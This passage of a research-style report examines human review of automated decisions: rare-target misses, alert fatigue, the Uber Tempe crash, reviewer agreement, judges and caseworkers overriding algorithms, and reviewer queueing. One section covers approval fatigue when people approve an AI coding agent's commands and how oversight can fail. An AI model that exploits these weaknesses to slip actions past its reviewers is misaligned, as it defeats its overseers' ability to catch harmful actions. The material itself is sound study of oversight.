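If p is the prevalence, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′. At a prevalence of 1% and a d′ of 2, c is 4.6/2, or 2.3. An employer that judges reviewers on the share of decisions they get right therefore rewards a criterion that misses about nine threats in ten. The neutral criterion is best only if missing a threat is 99 times as bad as escalating a harmless conversation. The company may well believe that it is, but with the neutral criterion it would need senior staff to handle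 about 165 escalations per 1,000 flags.

### Attention during a watch

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic study of fading attention, the clock test, in 1948, after wartime work on radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour.

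In Mackworth's clock test, someone who looked away from the dial for a second could miss the signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work, the image stays on the display until the expert moves on. A flagged conversation also stays on screen until the reviewer moves on. The clock test is therefore a better model of a safety driver's job, which requires catching a hazard as it appears, than of flag review.

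A reviewer whose mind has wandered can reread the conversation, but only if she realises she needs to. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and tracked how often participants' minds wandered. If they are right, some misses that seem to be caused by rarity are lapses of attention, and the remedies for the two problems overlap.

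### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, report that the participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

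Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who each searched 1,400 pictures. Half of them could not change an answer, and their results show what happens to the two quantities in signal detection theory. The last two columns are calculated from this half's average error rates.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
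| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

People could tell the pictures apart equally well in all three conditions, but they became steadily less willing to report a tool. The numbers are rough because false alarms were so rare. A rate of 0.06% is less than one false alarm per person.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger body of evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while the difference in d′ was small and could have been chance. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of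 the roughly 140 comparisons that met their inclusion criteria.

A stricter criterion describes the pattern of errors but doesn't explain what causes them. People may demand more evidence before they call something a target, or they may stop searching sooner. Fleck and Mitroff suspected a simpler cause. After hundreds of pictures without a tool, people might press "no" out of habit and notice a tool just too late. To test this, they gave the other half of their participants a key that reversed the previous answer. These participants initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, but only 10% after corrections. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses.

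Fleck and Mitroff's data are too limited to support their conclusion that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves. Even after corrections, misses rose from 4% when tools were common to 10% when they were rare, and a group of ten people is too small to tell whether this rise was due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff also report newer work by Wolfe's group in which people who received "speeding tickets" for answering too fast slowed down but still missed many targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as resistant to most attempts to reduce it. Hasty key presses probably explain some of the misses in fast laboratory tasks, but they are less likely to explain misses by a reviewer who spends six minutes on each case.

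### When rarity has the opposite effect

Caruso and colleagues found a much bigger shift towards "no" in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that a "no" was correct, so people learn to expect no target. Most reviewers get far less feedback, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect on them.

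In some tasks where people classify items one at a time, removing the feedback reverses the effect. As examples of a category become rarer, people start including cases they would once have left out, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. In other experiments without feedback, including one in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells, the criterion did not move reliably in either direction.

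This matters for the chatbot company because deciding whether a conversation is a threat is more like classification than finding a tool in a suitcase, and its reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. Because threats are rare, reviewers might overlook real ones, or they might treat angry jokes as threats because they see little that is worse. The company cannot predict which will happen from the luggage experiments, but it could find out by giving reviewers the same test conversations in busy and quiet periods.

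### Do trained staff make the same mistake?

The best evidence that experts miss more problems when problems are rare comes from a working hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast screening service's cases over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the clinic had missed 30% of the same cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary on the HealthManagement website.

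Because the cancers were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the gap. But the consequences of a false alarm changed along with prevalence, and they may explain some of the gap. In the clinic, a radiologist who reports a suspicious spot sends a woman for more tests and adds work for colleagues, while a false alarm in a research session has no consequences.

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that trained screeners also miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues combined comparisons of professionals and novices and found no reliable difference between them.

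Other studies of medical images found no effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a comprehensive radiology experiment from 2003 in which prevalence did not significantly affect accuracy. They suggest that speed explains this, since radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while participants in their own experiment took less than three seconds per picture. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy. The hospital result suggests that even slow, careful readers can miss more when problems are rare, but the size of the effect depends on the task.

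Laboratory experiments may also understate the effect of rarity, because in most of them targets appear in 2% to 5% of pictures. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and a particular kind of problem can be even rarer. In a study of a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the difference, since players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. Threat reviewers face both rarity and unfamiliarity, because one who sees several suicide threats a week may see a planned poisoning once in her career.

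### False alarms and dismissed alerts

Participants in the experiments on rare targets were already looking for them, but alert fatigue affects whether people look at all. Most research on alert fatigue comes from hospitals and clinics, where software interrupts doctors with drug warnings and test reminders.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians also received about 1,000 drug interaction and allergy warnings a year and accepted fewer than 1% of those.

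The researchers tested several explanations. Clinicians with more patients or more appointments did not accept fewer alerts, as they should have if tiredness from a heavy workload were the cause. Only one of six new reminders showed an early peak in acceptance and then a fall over the following months, as all of them should have if people simply grew used to an alert. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

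Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder they received per appointment. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. After dismissing a drug warning, clinicians dismissed 99.9% of its repeats. "Fatigue" may be a misleading name, because these clinicians behaved more as if they had learned that most alerts contained nothing new.

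These figures compare clinicians with one another, so they do not prove that sending a given doctor fewer reminders would make her accept a larger share of them. The researchers also had more than a million alerts, too many to check by hand for usefulness, so they used repetition as a stand-in for false alarms. Many dismissals were probably correct, for instance when a patient had already taken the same two drugs together without trouble. An acceptance rate below 1% may therefore reflect the quality of the warnings more than the doctors' performance.

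Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite have mixed results. In one, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which suggests that they grew used to the alerts. A systematic review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed. After one hospital removed irrelevant drug warnings, the share of warnings its pharmacists dismissed fell modestly, from 93% to 86%.

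*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff switched the alarms off or avoided using them. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

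The comparison with doctors is limited because an alert interrupts a doctor's main work, while reading flags is a reviewer's whole job. Reviewers therefore have less reason to resent the next flag, but they have the same reason to expect it to be false.

### The Tempe crash

The March 2018 crash in Tempe shows that a person's attention can lapse completely when a machine nearly always works. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

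Uber's test car was travelling at 45 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in.

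The operator was looking down toward her phone, which streamed the television show throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The operator had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. She and other operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, so the hazard was familiar, but she had little reason to expect the car to fail to handle it. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This goes well beyond Mackworth's finding, because she had stopped trying to watch, while his volunteers were still trying.

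Five months earlier, Uber would have put a second person in the car with her. In each test car, one person sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while another sat in the passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and recorded unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made the recording easier. Uber said that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars. According to the NTSB, the change gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet, and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties.

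Nobody can know whether a second operator would have prevented this crash. Pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight simulations. But the operator seems unlikely to have played a television show with a colleague in the next seat, who would probably have noticed it.

Uber also had a camera in each car that filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. In about ten months before the crash, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

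The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing that December, it went back to two people in each car and added a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

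### Approving an AI agent's actions

When a programmer must approve an AI coding agent's commands, the agent waits for her decision, whereas the Uber car did not wait for its operator. But she may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears, which can cause approval fatigue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

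An approval rate alone is as uninformative as an agreement rate. If a programmer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1 reviews 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, she catches 5 of the harmful ones, blocks 23 harmless ones and approves about 97% of the total. A programmer who reads nothing and blocks 28 commands at random also approves about 97%, but she will usually catch none of the harmful ones. If a company publishes only an approval rate, outsiders can't tell which kind of programmer it has.

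The time people take to approve a command is a little more informative than the approval rate. But average times are hard to interpret unless the company also reports what people were approving, because one second is enough to check a command that lists the files in a folder but not a long script. The most useful measure is the share of harmful commands that people stop, which requires knowing which commands were harmful, for example because someone planted them as a test. The study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent comes closer to this because it recorded the defects they missed. Those people were running the wrong checks, which approval rates and times would not have shown.

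Reviewers may also miss problems because of what the software shows them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer who sees a compact summary of code changes after all the tests have passed and cannot tell whether it includes the agent's riskiest decisions. Such a reviewer can seem careless when the interface has hidden the evidence she needed. Jarmak also warns that some systems record a reviewer's rejection but still let the agent carry out the action.

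In Fleck and Mitroff's prevalence experiments, people searching pictures often noticed a rare target just after pressing the wrong key, and most of their errors disappeared when they could take the answer back. The experiments didn't test people approving commands, but a programmer who has pressed "approve" 200 times in a row may also recognise a dangerous command just after approving it. She can undo the agent's edit to a file, but not its deletion of the company's only copy of a database.

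## How reliable are reviewers' judgements, and do their overrides improve decisions?

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a known right answer. Organisations that cannot check decisions this way can still measure agreement by comparing reviewers with one another. Consistency is whether a reviewer makes the same decision on seeing the same case again.

Reviewers can agree with each other and be consistent without being accurate. If they accept every label the software suggests, they will agree perfectly and each will be as consistent as the software, but they will pass on all of its mistakes.

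Measuring how often reviewers repeat their own decisions helps to explain why they disagree with each other. Suppose two reviewers at the chatbot company decide 20% of cases differently. If each also contradicts her own earlier decision on 20% of cases, they have the same standard but apply it erratically. If each nearly always repeats her earlier decision, they have different standards, and a manager can tell them which to use. The company could check this by slipping old cases back into the queue after the reviewers have forgotten them.

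A reviewer's standard can also shift for reasons unrelated to the cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied US judges who decide whether defendants go free before trial. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This is evidence that the average decision shifted, but it doesn't directly test consistency because no judge decided the same case twice.

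### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers at the chatbot company read the same 1,000 flagged conversations. Each escalates 50, and 25 of these are the same. They both close 925, so they agree on 950 conversations, or 95%. But each escalates only half of the conversations that the other escalates. Of the 75 conversations that at least one of them escalates, 50 have an outcome that depends on which reviewer opens the flag.

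The 95% is high mainly because both reviewers close nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them escalates, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two people who each escalated 5% of cases at random would both escalate 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them and both close 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 90.5%. The reviewers' kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

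| Each reviewer escalates | Both escalate | Same decision | Kappa | Share of one reviewer's escalations that the other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000, at random | 2.5 on average | 90.5% | 0 | 5% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 25 | 95% | 0.47 | 50% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 475 | 95% | 0.90 | 95% |

The last two pairs agree equally often, but only the last pair would treat most serious cases alike.

Researchers often describe a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 as "moderate". The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff recommended that reliability scores of this kind be at least 0.8, or at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions, according to *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026). These thresholds are conventions, and a company still has to decide how much disagreement it can tolerate in its own cases.

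Kappa measures agreement between reviewers, not accuracy. If all 75 conversations that at least one reviewer escalated contained real threats, each reviewer caught 50 and missed 25. If only the 25 that both escalated were real, each reviewer caught every threat and raised 25 false alarms. Kappa is 0.47 in both cases. Still, one reviewer must be wrong about each of the 50 disputed conversations, so the two made at least 25 mistakes each on average.

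### How often moderators disagree

Volunteers moderate each community on the discussion site Reddit, and the site logs their actions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 communities over five years and found that moderators disputed roughly one case in seven. Many disputes concerned behaviour such as trolling, where the user's intent was hard to judge. Reviewers of violent conversations have the same difficulty when deciding whether somebody is joking. The logs show a dispute only if a second moderator acts on the case, so they probably miss some disagreement.

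*Venire* (2024) cites two studies of large Reddit communities in which moderators judged the same comments separately. The moderators disagreed on 23% of comments in one study, with a kappa of 0.46, and on 13% in the other. Their judgements differed from the actual outcomes on Reddit more often, in 26% and 28% of cases respectively. Moderators at work may have had more context or less time than those in the studies, so the larger mismatch doesn't mean that either group was careless.

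Rare categories can produce high raw agreement and a low kappa in real data too. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral with a kappa of 0.50. When they marked scams, they agreed on more than 97% of posts, but their average kappa was only 0.25. Two people who each marked 19 posts in 1,000 as scams, and agreed on only five of them, would produce almost exactly these figures. For adult content, the annotators' raw agreement was also above 97%, but kappa was 0.71. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the low kappa for scams, which the annotators also found harder to label consistently.

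Written rules improve agreement somewhat. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic Facebook posts twice, once by Facebook's published standards and once by their own opinion of what the platform should remove. Agreement (kappa) was 0.52 with the standards and 0.37 without them.

Platforms try to raise agreement further by leaving less to the reviewer's judgement. According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a language model that applies content policies, companies generally give front-line moderators black-and-white rules that require as little personal judgement as possible. The rules often include instructions on when to escalate. More experienced staff can consider a rule's purpose, but they work too slowly to review more than a tiny fraction of cases.

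A strict rule can make reviewers agree more often but judge less accurately. If the chatbot company told reviewers to escalate only conversations in which the user names both a victim and a date, reviewers would rarely disagree. But they would also close the conversation of a man who described his plan in detail without saying when he would carry it out.

### When the right answer is another person's opinion

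Companies often measure a reviewer's accuracy by having a senior reviewer decide a sample of cases again and counting every difference as the first reviewer's mistake. But senior reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose both reviewers are right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are independent. They will agree when both are right (81% of cases) or both are wrong (1%), so the first reviewer will score 82% even though she is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who was always right would score only 90%, while software that had learned to imitate the senior reviewer, including the mistakes, could score 100%.

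Any comparison of software with reviewers, including Meta's claim that its AI makes fewer mistakes than its moderators, therefore depends on whose decisions counted as correct. The comparison favours the software if the same people also supplied the software's training examples.

Human judges disagree most on difficult cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), AI models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, and human annotators then judged cases on which two models had disagreed. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.27 on which decision was better and 0.25 on which model had cited the more suitable part of the policy. Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample of posts, but organisations often send people the cases that software finds difficult. If two experts cannot agree on such a case, scoring a reviewer against one of them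 mostly measures whether she thinks like that expert.

Later events provide a better check on some decisions. A defendant released before trial either returns to court or does not, and an investigation may establish that a child needs help. The strongest field studies of overrides use such outcomes.

### What an override has to achieve

In a yes-or-no case, an override improves the decision if the software was wrong. If a wrong yes is as serious as a wrong no, a reviewer's overrides help overall only when more than half of them are correct. This is harder to achieve when the software is usually right.

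The reviewer in the earlier example is right in 80% of cases, and the software is right in 94%. In every 1,000 cases, they disagree on 188 where the software is right and 48 where the reviewer is right. If she overrode the software every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 94% to 80%.

She does better if she can tell which disagreements to act on. If she overrides in 30 of the 48 cases where she is right and 20 of the 188 where she is wrong, accuracy rises to 95%. If she overrides in the same 30 but in 40 of the 188, it falls to 93%. To break even, she has to be about four times as likely to act on a disagreement when she is right as when she is wrong.

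When a reviewer should override a label depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a threat is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should override a "harmless" label whenever the chance of a real threat is above one in eleven. She should override a "threat" label only if she puts the chance that the conversation is harmless above ten in eleven.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, so that results from experiments with different scoring systems could be combined.

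People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures used in these experiments, an organisation would have done slightly better on average by using only the stronger of the two.

That comparison is demanding because an organisation has to know in advance which performer is stronger. It may also be slightly unfair to the combination. When two measured scores are close, the higher one is partly due to luck, so choosing it after the fact overstates that performer's ability.

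The effect depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone, which matters more for review than the average does. Combining the two improved on both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people used equally accurate AI on different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
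|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. On the hotel reviews, people did barely better than chance, so they probably couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

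The effect size (g) was −0.27 for tasks that, like most review, required choosing between fixed options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference overall.

The experiments varied widely, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. Most also tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, describes a system in which AI agents find new experiments on generative AI, extract the results and update the analysis. It reports results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

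The finding therefore seems to hold for generative AI, but only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the stricter comparison, and the outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as correct decisions. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so some extraction errors may remain.

Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In most human review, by contrast, the AI decides the whole case and a person then decides it again. The 2024 analysis contained only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to settle whether this works better. The newer analysis has more, but it compares different experiments, and those that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

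### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested overrides by working judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Before deciding whether to release a defendant, a judge received a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again before the case ended. By law, judges could consider only these two risks.

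A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because more of her defendants are in jail. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed from releasing the 70% with the lowest risk scores instead.

Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the more lenient judges' records to estimate how defendants with a given score would have behaved if a stricter judge had released them.

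On average, the judges' overrides led to 24 more cases of misconduct for every 1,000 defendants released, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted misconduct by its cost to society. However, an arrest is an imperfect measure of whether someone committed a crime, and the judges might have been pursuing a goal that the study did not measure. For example, a judge who considered how detention affects a defendant's family would look less skilled in this study than she was by her own standard.

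Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates would not have distinguished them. To find what did, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the information the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the predictions of their own decisions, which suggests that they gained from information the algorithms lacked. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, because they also had extra information but using it made their decisions worse.

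In a survey about when they set money bail, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

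Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when their software made errors. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send each case for investigation ("screen it in"). In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20. It labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and call screeners need a supervisor's approval to close these without an investigation.

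The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong information, often a zero where the family had a history, so some of the scores screeners saw were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these decisions, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

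The staff resisted less often when scores were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so the label seems to have influenced them somewhat even when it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that staff discounted scores that were too high but below the top of the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could hear the caller and open the same county records that the tool had read incorrectly. If the tool counted no earlier reports about a family, a screener could check the records and find three. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people trained with it from the start might not check the records as readily.

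These results don't contradict the bail study, which compared judges with an algorithm that was working as designed, whereas the call screeners were correcting one whose inputs were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have produced, so they didn't test whether staff could improve on a correctly calculated score. They also used past records, in which the faulty scores weren't assigned at random. Some mismatches arose because case details changed after the call, although the researchers think this mattered less than the fault.

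### Fraud findings in Michigan

In 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When an employer's wage records conflicted with a benefit claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 or 14 days, the system found by default that they had committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had said they did not mean to mislead anyone. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

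Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later re-examined cases from the previous two years. It published the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency originally made the fraud finding | Cases re-examined | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer resolved the case | 40,195 | 85% |
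| The computer started the case and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(An earlier and widely quoted error rate of 93% came from about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.)

The error rate was about half as high in the second group, but investigators may not have caused the difference. Cases were not assigned to the two groups at random, and the groups probably differed from the start. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency described the second group as cases that later involved staff and "contact with the claimant". Since MiDAS treated a failure to respond as fraud, a group of people the agency had managed to reach should contain fewer false findings, whatever the staff did.

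Staff involvement did not always mean that a person had weighed the evidence. A federal judge described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants against companies that had helped build the system. Staff who decided a case could use the same decision rules as MiDAS, including the one that treated silence as fraud. In one claimant's file, employees had opened two cases and the computer had completed the remaining steps within seconds. In another, employees' names appeared beside nearly every step, but the agency had sent the claimant's questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and did not resend it after she gave a new address. The agency still found that she had committed fraud, and she later won her appeal.

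If many cases in the second group were like these, the 44% is a poor measure of what a careful investigator would have achieved. That would bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making human review look less useful than it could be.

A reversal also did not always prove that the original finding was false. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), issued part-way through the agency's review of the second group, reports that in 72% of the reversals the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks and then lost his job would seem to have earned wages every week, including the weeks when he claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get, so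 some of those claimants may have been working while they claimed benefits. The final figures also leave out 4,955 cases that claimants had already settled through appeals, and the two groups may have appealed at different rates.

The records therefore can't show how much the investigators helped, but they do show that the agency later withdrew more than four in ten of the fraud findings in the group it had referred to staff. One reason may be the averaged wages. An investigator who had only the quarterly total and followed the agency's method for dividing it would make the same mistake as the computer. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency changed its finding after reaching the claimant and learning something new.

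### What the reviewer knows that the software doesn't

A reviewer is most likely to improve on good software when she has relevant information that it lacks. The call screeners could see the family history that the tool had recorded as zero, and the better judges seem to have learned something useful about the defendants in front of them. A reviewer can also be better at interpreting the same information, as people were with the bird photographs, but that advantage lasts only until the software becomes better at the task.

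Reviewers need more than extra information, which most of the bail judges had and would have done better to ignore. They have to know which facts predict the outcome, and that is hard to learn if nobody tells them how their earlier cases ended. They also need time to examine each case and permission to disagree. In Allegheny County, staff closed about a third of the "mandatory" cases without an investigation, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval. A consultant to Michigan's agency had proposed a similar rule requiring a manager to approve any decision that went against the computer's recommendation. Such a rule could stop bad overrides, but it also makes it easier to agree with the computer than to disagree.

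Some of a reviewer's advantages are temporary. Once the county knew about the fault in its tool, it could fix it instead of relying on staff to notice each wrong score. A lasting advantage has to come from facts that are hard to enter in a database beforehand, such as what a caller says about a child that morning.

At the chatbot company, the reviewer mostly reads the same text the classifier scored. She may be better than the classifier at recognizing a joke, but she can't tell from one conversation whether the man owns a gun or has a colleague by that name. If the company let her read his earlier conversations, which the classifier had not scored together, she would have a better reason to overrule it.

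## How does the number of reviewers affect what is escalated, and how fast?

If the chatbot company's reviewer reads a man's earlier conversations as well as the flagged one, she may judge his case more accurately, but she will spend longer on it, and the flags queued behind it will have to wait. How long they wait depends mainly on how busy the team already is.

### Arrivals, handling time and utilisation

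Suppose the company's reviewers receive 90 flags an hour and take six minutes to read and decide each one. The arrival rate, λ, is 90 an hour, and the handling time, h, is a tenth of an hour. Multiplying them gives a load, a, of 9, which is the number of reviewers the incoming work would keep constantly busy. Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that incoming cases take up, so for n reviewers it is a/n. Ten reviewers would have a utilisation of 90%.

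Nine reviewers have exactly enough hours to handle the average inflow, but their backlog still tends to keep growing because flags arrive unevenly. A flag arrives every 40 seconds on average, but five arrive in some minutes and none in others. During quiet periods, some reviewers have nothing to read, and they can't use that time to review flags that haven't arrived yet.

Eight reviewers can handle only 80 of the 90 flags that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by ten an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 flags are waiting and a new one will wait about an hour. The eight reviewers can stop the backlog from growing only if they handle each flag in less than 5 minutes 20 seconds.

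Little's law, which the American researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the backlog to the wait:

average number of cases waiting = arrival rate × average wait.

By Little's law, if 90 flags arrive each hour and an average of 450 are waiting, the average wait is five hours. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of work, as long as the backlog is not growing or shrinking over the long run. An auditor can use it to check a company's figures. With that inflow and backlog, for example, a claimed average wait of one hour must be wrong. But individual waits could still vary widely, since reviewers could be opening half of the flags at once and leaving the others for ten hours.

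### The Erlang C formula

To predict the wait from the number of reviewers, planners often use the Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges in the 1910s. The probability that a new case has to wait is

C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)! + X), where X = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a).

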